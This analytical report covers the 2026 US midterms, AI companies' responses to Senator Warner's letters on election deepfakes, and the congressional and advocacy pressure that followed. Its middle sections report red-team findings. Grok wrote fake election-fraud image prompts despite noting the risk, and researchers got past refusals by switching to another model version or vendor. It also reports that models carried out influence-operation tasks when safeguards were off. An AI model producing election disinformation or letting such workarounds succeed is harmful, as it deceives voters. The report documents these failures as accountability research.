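Warner had invited each company to make a public commitment but set no deadline. In 2024 his office published 20 replies to his earlier questions. It does not appear to have published any in 2026, though some companies may have answered privately. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an election plan that spring, but neither plan mentioned him. As of June 10, Bernard had found no comparable plan from any other major company, although Google's general elections page referred to generative AI several times.

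The companies did answer a different letter. On May 13, Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would keep political bias and false information from reaching voters, MeriTalk reported. In a July letter to federal agencies, published by the Office of Rep. Mike Lawler (2026), the two wrote that the companies had replied and acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards. The deadline probably helped, and a Republican's signature perhaps did too, since his party controlled Congress.

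### OpenAI

OpenAI's plan came closest to what Warner wanted. The company released it on May 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026).

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding Google's SynthID watermark to the company's images, which already carried content credentials. The watermark also covers images made by other companies' apps through OpenAI's API, the service that lets them use its models. This achieves much of the aim of Warner's request about resellers, without relying on each reseller to add a mark. But Warner had also asked for "prominent visible watermarks," and people can't see SynthID or content credentials by looking at an image.

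OpenAI also previewed a website where anyone can upload an image and check it for the company's watermark or for content credentials. Warner had asked for rapid-response channels for journalists and civil society groups. OpenAI's site is open to more people, but it handles only images, not video or audio.

#### Limits on campaigns

OpenAI refused to run political ads on its platform in 2026. It also banned "scaled campaign messaging", which means using its products to mass-produce or distribute material for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives examples:

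| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Internal memos, research summaries and budgets | Campaign emails, texts and robocalls |
| Helping a person draft a speech that someone will deliver | Personalized ads, even if a human reviews them first |
| Brainstorming slogans | Choosing which voters should get which message |
| Analyzing polls | Fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media |

The rules apply to everyone, not just official campaigns. They would be hard to enforce in borderline cases, because a script for a speech looks much like a script for an ad. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. The Post presented this as campaigns using AI despite the limits, but a subscription doesn't prove that a campaign broke the rules, since it may have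 wanted help with budgets and memos.

OpenAI also endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and a bill that would have a federal agency write voluntary AI guidelines for election offices. Bernard notes that neither bill appears to burden the companies whose models make the fakes, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them.

The company did look for people misusing its products. According to Ahmed, it reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had placed almost 100 fabricated news stories in outlets around the world under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The case shows that the company had investigators who could find a foreign campaign, although this one used text and invented reporters, so it was not the kind of impersonation Warner had in mind.

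#### The October cartoon rule

On October 20, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image when someone asks for a picture of election interference or one that might discourage people from voting. A request for a picture of very long lines at a polling place, for example, produces an illustration that viewers are unlikely to mistake for news footage.

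OpenAI's rule is a sensible compromise, because a cartoonist or teacher can still get a picture. But OpenAI described it as covering scenes of interference, not candidates, so it would not necessarily affect a fake speech like the one in the NRSC's Talarico video. It also came a day after early voting opened in Texas. Someone could presumably give the cartoon to another company's tool and ask for a realistic version.

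### Google and YouTube

Google had most of the technology Warner wanted before he sent the letters. It invented the SynthID watermark, applies it to everything its AI products generate, and helped develop the C2PA standard. Anyone can upload an image, video or audio file to Gemini and ask whether it carries the watermark. The check found the watermark in Greg Abbott's picture of a female Talarico, which showed that a Google tool had helped make or edit a misleading image about a candidate.

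YouTube's likeness detection probably matches one of Warner's requests more closely than anything else the companies did. To enroll, a person gives YouTube proof of identity and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploads for that face and shows the person any matching video so they can request its removal. But the tool covers only YouTube.

When the letters were sent, Google already had a disclosure rule for political ads, which predates the 2024 election, and broader rules against deceptive ads and manipulated media.

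Google has been less open about preventing fakes. Bernard found that Google's elections page did not explain what stops people from making deceptive content with Gemini or its video generator, Veo. Google's recent bulletin on influence operations did not mention any that used its generative AI. There may have been none, or Google may not have found or reported them.

Ahmed reported that images the Brennan Center's researchers got from Google's Gemini had a visible watermark in the spring but not in October. Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, is still useful to platforms that check for it, but a voter who sees the picture in a group chat now has no visible clue that it was made with AI.

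### Meta

Meta published a statement on the 2026 elections that described labels for AI-generated ads, the use of C2PA data to identify AI content in ordinary posts, and extra security for public figures' accounts. According to Bernard, the statement did not describe any safeguards for Meta AI, which people can use to make deepfakes. The terms of Meta's Llama models forbid using them to create or promote disinformation, but Meta can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

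In January 2025, more than a year before Warner's letters, Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking program, which it replaced with user-written Community Notes. Under the old program, independent organizations checked posts, and Meta showed the false ones to fewer people. When Warner asked platforms to enlist independent media to verify content, he was therefore asking Meta to restore something similar.

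On August 17, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat whose district includes Meta's headquarters, announced a letter from 18 lawmakers to Mark Zuckerberg. The letter criticized Meta for ending fact-checking and for reportedly handing more of its integrity reviews to AI (Graham, 2026, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*). Among other things, the lawmakers asked how Meta's staff and budget for protecting elections compared with 2020 and 2024. Meta does not appear to have published those figures.

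Mullin's office also criticized a tool that Meta had launched within the previous month. The office said the tool let people make deepfakes of other users without their consent, and that Meta withdrew it soon afterward. Four months earlier, Warner had asked vendors to search for impersonation made with their products.

The office's other example shows a gap in Warner's list. A 22-year-old medical student in India used AI to invent "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer with thousands of subscribers. Instagram eventually removed the account for fraudulent activity. Because Hart didn't exist, no victim could report the account or be warned by Instagram.

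### xAI and X

xAI did the least of the four companies, at least in public. Bernard found no clear election policies at the company, and cited the San Francisco Standard's report that Grok would happily endorse candidates.

Grok also helped make fakes more readily than most chatbots. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Lawrence Norden said the Brennan Center's researchers had asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for generating false evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused. Grok's response warned that some of the images could lead to civil unrest, noted that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, and provided the prompts anyway. In later tests it left out the remark about the list but still wrote the prompts.

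This weakness was known by August 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) reported that other mainstream image generators had stronger guardrails than Grok. xAI therefore had about two years, and two elections, to add a rule that its competitors already had.

X did somewhat more, suspending some of the accounts that spread the Russian fakes and labeling some AI media. It didn't volunteer to do what Warner asked, which is unsurprising given that it has fought state deepfake laws in court.

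### The other recipients

Anthropic released its plan on April 24, five weeks after the letters. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time.

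The company also simulated longer conversations in which someone tries to run an influence operation step by step. The models did worse in these, with Opus responding appropriately in 94 percent of cases and Sonnet in 90 percent. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation by themselves. They refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but when the safeguards were off, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another new model, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic was grading its own products, though it did publish some unfavorable results.

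These tests are more relevant to Warner's requests about impersonation campaigns than to those about marking media.

As of June, Microsoft did not appear to have updated the election commitments it made before 2024. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July and by September was attaching new credentials to the files it labeled. ElevenLabs and Snap had election policies and some safeguards, according to Bernard.

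Adobe, Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit and Synthesia do not seem to have released plans for the midterms, though some had relevant features, such as Adobe's content credentials and Pinterest's AI labels. Midjourney's apparent lack of a plan is more worrying because the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got election disinformation images from it in 65 percent of test runs, the worst result of the tools it tested. This happened even though Midjourney's guidelines banned attempts to influence elections.

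### How the four main companies compare

The table compares the companies' public record up to the election with six of the measures Warner requested. Some of these measures combine a request to vendors with a similar one to platforms. A company may have done more in private, especially on licences.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google and YouTube | Meta | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach credentials and visible watermarks | Partly done: invisible marks on images | Partly done: invisible marks, but no visible one on Gemini images in October | Partly done: no credentials on media from meta.ai in March | No public evidence of credentials |
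| Extend marking to resellers | Partly done: marks images made through its API | Partly done: watermark covers all its AI products | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Screen uploads for marks | Does not apply | Partly done: YouTube labeled 5 of 8 test files | Partly done: Instagram labeled 14 of 17 | Partly done: X labeled 7 of 17 |
| Help journalists and civil society verify media | Partly done: public checking site | Partly done: Gemini checks for SynthID | No public evidence, and US fact-checking ended | No public evidence |
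| Look for impersonation and warn victims | Partly done: investigates misuse | Done on YouTube, for people who enroll | Partly done: disrupts influence campaigns | Partly done: suspended some accounts |
| Keep a public database of violations | Does not apply | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

Companies seem to have been more willing to take steps that also improved their products, such as marking images, than to publish a record of their failures.

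### Did the tools refuse to make election fakes?

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 by asking them for false evidence of the kind that election deniers often cite. Every tool produced at least some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

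The chatbots handled text much better than images, so one might explain why mail ballots are secure and then help create a picture of someone tampering with them. Six of them rejected every election conspiracy theory the researchers raised, even under repeated questioning, though about half of their answers contained a factual error or a bad citation.

Some refusals were easy to get around:

- **Switching versions.** ChatGPT's slower version declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo and offered one marked as fictional. The researchers took that to the faster version, which removed the mark when they asked.
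- **Switching companies.** The video and image company Runway, which got no letter from Warner, drew someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back.

Both examples are a problem for the letters' company-by-company approach, because one vendor's safeguards matter less if a competitor, or another version of the same product, will complete the request.

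The researchers repeated their image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements. That company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered the prompts with cartoons and its slower version refused to make the memo. Gemini had dropped its visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

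OpenAI may partly have been restoring an earlier level of protection. In August 2024, ChatGPT refused when journalists asked it for a picture of ballot-box stuffing. In the Brennan Center's first round of 2026 tests, it sometimes produced realistic fakes. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

None of this directly shows whether the tools would make deepfakes of candidates, Warner's main worry. The Brennan Center tested scenes and documents, and nobody appears to have published a similar test with the 2026 candidates. In the month before the 2024 vote, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates (Greene et al., 2025), so a company can refuse such requests on a large scale. But that count doesn't include the requests that got through, and campaigns in 2026 clearly found some tool that would make their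 ads.

### The election "war rooms"

OpenAI announced its Election Operations Center on October 28, six days before the election. The center brought several teams together to look for misuse, enforce the company's rules and respond to problems until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Parks (2026) wrote in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI also wanted to stop its own models from acting in a "rogue way". Warner's letters were about people misusing AI and did not address that danger.

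Anthropic also set up a war room. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the idea "an old playbook", and Facebook had opened one before the 2018 midterms. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI had described a similar group, drawn from its safety, legal, engineering and policy teams, that would quickly investigate abuse.

A war room can shorten the time between a report and a response, which matters most in the last days of a campaign, but each company can monitor only its own products. Neither company appears to have published an account of what its war room found, so it is unclear whether the war rooms made a difference.

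### The fear of looking biased

AI companies had a political reason to be cautious, since Republicans were already accusing them of bias. Bernard recalls that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave money to support election offices in 2020. The donation was politically neutral, but Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail.

Both new election plans reflect this worry. Anthropic put political bias first, ahead of misuse. It reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had scored 95 and 96 percent on its test of even-handedness, which checks, for example, whether a model defends one side at length and gives the other a single sentence. OpenAI ended its plan with a section on political bias. Both companies also mark a model down for refusing to discuss certain political topics. Bernard doubts that refusing is a sign of bias, and suspects that the companies were thinking of conservative complaints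 about censorship.

Neutrality is especially awkward with deepfakes because Republicans made most of the AI ads. A company that enforced an even-handed rule would have acted mostly against them, and could have expected complaints from the party in power.

That may explain which steps the companies chose. A watermark goes on every image, no matter who requested it. A company that bans all political ads, or turns every ballot-stuffing scene into a cartoon, doesn't have to judge a particular candidate's video. Deciding whether the NRSC's Talarico ad was deceptive would have been much riskier. No company has said this was its reasoning.

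Norden thinks the changed political climate has let many companies "off the hook". In August he could no longer find the website where they had posted the Tech Accord.

### What can the letters take credit for?

Probably very little. Nearly every step that matches a request has another plausible explanation:

- **Watermarks and checking tools.** OpenAI was using content credentials by 2024. A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026 also requires AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. OpenAI had good reason to prepare for it in May, whether or not Warner had written.
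- **The May election plan.** CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* describes the plan as building on the industry's 2024 commitments. OpenAI also released it two weeks after Lawler and Gottheimer wrote, and it covers their main subjects, political bias and accurate voting information.
- **The cartoon rule.** Warner never asked vendors to refuse or alter a request. The Brennan Center had published its results in early August and contacted the major AI companies the same day, which makes its tests a likelier influence.
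- **Anthropic's safeguards.** The company had introduced its election banners and first described its testing in 2024.
- **Likeness detection.** YouTube had opened the tool to some of its creators in October 2025, five months before the letters.

According to Norden, the California law lets a company mark its images in a way that only its own tool can read. Warner's request for "consensus-based" credentials would have fixed that weakness. Norden said that when the Brennan Center retested chatbots after the law took effect, only Gemini used the hidden data to get better at spotting AI images. OpenAI's decision to use Google's watermark was a step toward a shared system and went beyond the law's requirements as Norden described them. Of the companies' actions, this is perhaps the one the letters are most likely to have encouraged, though OpenAI gave no sign that they had.

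The requests that nobody else was pressing on the companies are a stricter test of whether the letters had a strong effect. No company appears to have announced a public database of violations, a staffed rapid-response channel for journalists, or new licence terms requiring resellers to mark media. The letters may still have strengthened the position of employees who already wanted such measures, or led a company to announce a planned one sooner, but only the companies' internal records could show that.

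## What pressure followed the letters, and what power lay behind it?

Warner could not make any of the 17 companies answer his March letters, because his party was in the minority. Over the next seven months, members of Congress and advocacy groups sent companies at least five more letters about the election. In the last one, Warner and three other senior Democrats accused the industry of "backsliding". Democrats then won both chambers. All four signers are in line to lead committees after January 3, 2027, when they could call the companies' executives to testify.

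### What a senator's letter can do

Any senator can write to a company, but the company can ignore the letter. Only a committee can compel an answer, by issuing a subpoena for documents or testimony. The chairman normally decides when to hold hearings and on what subjects. The Intelligence Committee's members vote on whether to authorize a subpoena, and in 2026 Republicans held the majority. As vice chairman, Warner was better placed to press the intelligence agencies than companies such as Meta or Midjourney, because the law requires the agencies, but not the companies, to keep his committee informed.

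A letter from a minority-party senator works mostly through publicity. Reporters may cover it, and a company that ignores it may have to explain itself if something goes wrong. The letter can also create a written record. Warner's 2024 questions drew 20 replies, which the Brennan Center later used to grade the companies. His March letters produced no published replies, so in October he could say he had warned the companies, but he had no new promises to quote.

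Companies also have to consider who will be in charge next. In March, that consideration gave them little reason to worry about Warner, since Democrats faced long odds in the Senate. By late October, Himes described "a very challenging election" for Trump's party, according to *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026).

Even a chairman cannot always get a company to testify by asking. In September 2024, when Warner still led the committee, executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft testified about threats to that year's election. X's witness left the company shortly before the hearing, and X sent nobody else. A subpoena is harder to avoid. The Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of Discord, Snap and X in November 2023 after they resisted testifying about child safety, and all three appeared in January 2024.

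### Who else wrote to the companies

| Sent or announced in 2026 | Senders | Recipients | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Warner | 17 AI, software and social media companies | Manipulated media |
| May 13 | Lawler (Republican) and Gottheimer (Democrat) | Seven AI companies | Biased or wrong answers from chatbots |
| June 17 | 24 advocacy groups | Technology executives in general | Misuse of AI and social media to mislead voters |
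| August 17 | Mullin and 18 other House Democrats | Meta | Weaker election safeguards |
| August 26 | Warner and Padilla | Prediction market companies | Payments to influencers who spread false claims |
| October 20 | Padilla, Warner, Himes and Morelle | Social media companies and AI developers | False voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content |

Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) is the June letter. The groups that signed it include the NAACP, Common Cause and the teachers' union AFT. Like Warner, they wanted content credentials, watermarks and better ways to report abuse, but they went further than he had in several ways:

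- **Removal.** Platforms should ban false or misleading election information and take it down quickly. Warner had asked only for clear rules.
- **Fact-checking.** Platforms should bring back professional fact-checkers in the United States instead of relying on notes written by users.
- **A special election period.** Platforms should step up their efforts from 90 days before the vote until officials certified the results. That period began on August 5, seven weeks after the letter.
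- **Public figures.** Every company should report, before and after the election, what problems it had found, how it had found them and what it had done.
- **The Tech Accord.** Companies should commit to it again, or for the first time, for future elections.

The reporting request would have filled a large gap in Warner's list, because outsiders still can't tell how many election deepfakes a platform catches. The groups wanted the figures broken down by which rule a post violated, its language, and whether a user or a machine flagged it.

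Their request about chatbots is more debatable. They wanted chatbots to refer questions about when, where or how to vote to election offices or other trusted sources instead of answering them. They also wanted chatbots to restrict responses to any question about elections or candidates, or at least warn clearly that the answer might be wrong. Sending people elsewhere would prevent some bad answers but also keep chatbots from giving good ones.

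Mullin's letter to Meta contains nine questions, several about figures that only Meta has. According to Mullin's office, the lawmakers asked how long Meta takes on average to remove AI-generated political content other than ads, and how quickly it answers reports from election officials. They also asked whether influencers must disclose who pays them for political posts. That was a good question to ask in August, since influencers helped spread the Russian fakes about Talarico two months later, although they did so on X rather than on Meta's platforms.

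Two of the signers had been targets of manipulated media. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appeared in the fake hotel scene with Thomas Massie. In 2019 someone slowed down a real clip of Nancy Pelosi to make her sound drunk, and Facebook refused to take it down.

Warner's next letter to companies, written with Padilla, had less to do with deepfakes. It went to prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. According to *Sen. Mark Warner and Sen. Alex Padilla Demand Answers* (lowkell, 2026), a post on the Democratic blog Blue Virginia, the companies were paying influencers who had spread falsehoods, including claims of widespread fraud in federal elections.

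Other senators criticized companies publicly without sending a letter. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia criticized AI developers and social media companies in September, after AI-generated posts with false news about his health went viral. Office of Sen. Raphael Warnock's *Warnock Calls Out AI Developers, Social Media Companies, After Bizarre Health Hoax* (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if someone posted fake stories about candidates "hours before an election". The fake accusations against Talarico appeared five weeks later, though with two weeks left to rebut them.

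### The October letter

DiMolfetta (2026) reported the letter on October 20 in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. The signers wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Padilla's office announced the letter the next day in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The release quotes the signers urging chief executives to do more on election security in the "final days" of the campaign rather than cut back.

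Warner had asked companies in March to adopt new measures, and by October he and his colleagues were also asking them to keep existing ones. The charge of backsliding applies more to Meta, which had ended its US fact-checking program, and Google, which had dropped the visible watermark from Gemini's images, than to OpenAI, which had added a watermark.

The October letter also covered false voting information, not just manipulated media. That would include a plain text post with the wrong polling hours, even if no one used AI to write it.

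The choice of signers was an improvement on March, when Warner had written alone, from a committee that does not handle campaign advertising. Padilla and Morelle were the senior Democrats on the Senate and House committees that handle federal elections, and Himes was the senior Democrat on House Intelligence. Together they could credibly promise to follow up on both foreign fakes and American campaign ads.

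The timing was much worse because Texans had started voting the day before the letter became public. With two weeks left, a platform could move moderators to election work or restore an old rule, but it could hardly build a new detection system.

#### Was this the letter to 25 companies?

On October 21, the day Padilla's office announced the joint letter, Warner told Virginia reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies. He probably meant the joint letter, since the subject and timing match. But Belmore describes it as Warner's letter and mentions no other signers, so Warner could have meant a separate one. If it was the joint letter, it went to at least eight companies that he had left out in March. The number of recipients doesn't match the 27 signatories of the Tech Accord.

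"They have hugely failed at this," Warner said of the companies' promise to take down or clearly label election fakes. The accord promised less than he described. But his judgment of the results is harsh, not wrong, because most of the realistic fakes that researchers found in real posts in September had no AI label.

### Is a letter like this a form of censorship?

Many conservatives argue that a company can't treat a lawmaker's request like anyone else's, because lawmakers can hold hearings about the company or write laws that hurt it. They say the company may then remove lawful speech that the government could not ban directly.

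Democrats had been accused of censorship before. In September 2024, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and other Democrats wrote to 11 social media and messaging companies about false claims on how officials run and certify elections. *Democrat Senators Demand Big Tech Censor Americans Ahead Of Election* (2024), in the conservative outlet The Federalist, called this a demand for a "massive censorship campaign" and noted that the senators wanted companies to "de-amplify and/or remove" disinformation. Warner's hearing that month drew similar accusations, according to Feiner's *Censorship accusations loom over Big Tech hearing on election threats*.

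The Supreme Court had decided two relevant cases a few months earlier. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The NRA said she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her power over a company to punish the NRA for its views.

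In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether federal officials' contacts with platforms had violated the First Amendment. It ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, partly because the platforms had begun moderating the kinds of posts at issue before the officials got involved. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the officials had violated the First Amendment, and called their conduct subtler than Vullo's but "no less coercive".

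Warner's March letters were far less coercive than the conduct alleged in *Vullo*. He had no power to fine or license the companies, and he offered them no favors. According to the text published by his office, he ended by writing that he would "welcome your public commitment". The aftermath is even better evidence, since none of the companies answered publicly and nothing seems to have happened to them.

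The October letter is a slightly harder case. Its signers accused the companies of doing too little, and they might control four committees within 11 weeks. If they asked for removals, as Warner's remark about taking down fakes suggests, the risk to lawful speech was greater than in March, when he mostly wanted labels and better information. But a committee chairman can't fine a company, and public criticism is an ordinary part of politics. To win a lawsuit, someone whose video was removed would also have to show that the platform acted because of the letter. *Murthy* makes this difficult even when official pressure did lead to the removal, so a lack of successful lawsuits would not prove that companies felt free to refuse.

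The advocacy groups could ask for removals more freely, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private organizations.

### What Republicans worried about

All four October signers were Democrats, as were Mullin and his 18 colleagues. This made the letters easier for Republicans to dismiss, especially since Republicans had made most of the AI ads.

Republicans also had concerns about AI and elections, often about bias. Lawler and Gottheimer wrote in May that "a small bias in either direction" could influence voters when one chatbot answers questions for tens of millions of people. They argued that AI companies' duties were becoming more like those of a broadcaster or publisher than those of a software company.

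According to MeriTalk, Lawler and Gottheimer asked what data the companies trained their models on, how they checked that data for political balance, and whether they would publish audits of their models' answers about candidates before November. They also wanted political answers to include sources and a confidence level. They wanted chatbots to answer election questions more carefully, whereas the advocacy groups preferred that chatbots say less about elections.

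One of their requests also raises the coercion problem. The two politicians asked private companies to promise not to push official campaign and congressional websites down in their results, which would protect the visibility of politicians' own material. Like Warner's, their request included no threat.

Republican senators have also sponsored bills on deceptive political deepfakes and AI disclaimers, so Warner could probably have found a Republican to sign at least some of his requests. A joint letter would have been harder to dismiss as partisan, though it might have had to leave out any criticism of the administration.

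### What changes in January

Warner won reelection on November 3 and is the obvious candidate to chair the Intelligence Committee again, though the Senate majority leader makes that choice. He remains vice chairman until the new Congress convenes, and his office used that title two weeks after the vote in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026).

As chairman, Warner could schedule a hearing on the Russian fakes and ask his colleagues to approve subpoenas. If a company refused to comply, the Senate could seek a federal court order. The committee could subpoena internal emails showing whether anyone at the 17 companies acted on his March letters. The NRSC's ads fit an intelligence committee less well because no foreign government made them, so Padilla's and Morelle's committees would be better places to examine them.

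Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The group also hoped Democrats would focus more on consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology.

The committees will have to divide their time between election deepfakes and other technology issues. Hendrix and Jackson keep a tracker of the technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue. One of its ten categories covers platforms, privacy and elections, but in late November the chipmaker Nvidia dominated the new entries. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Three House committees, still under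 Republican control, had already scheduled an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for December 1. Warner does not appear to have announced an investigation into how the companies handled election deepfakes.
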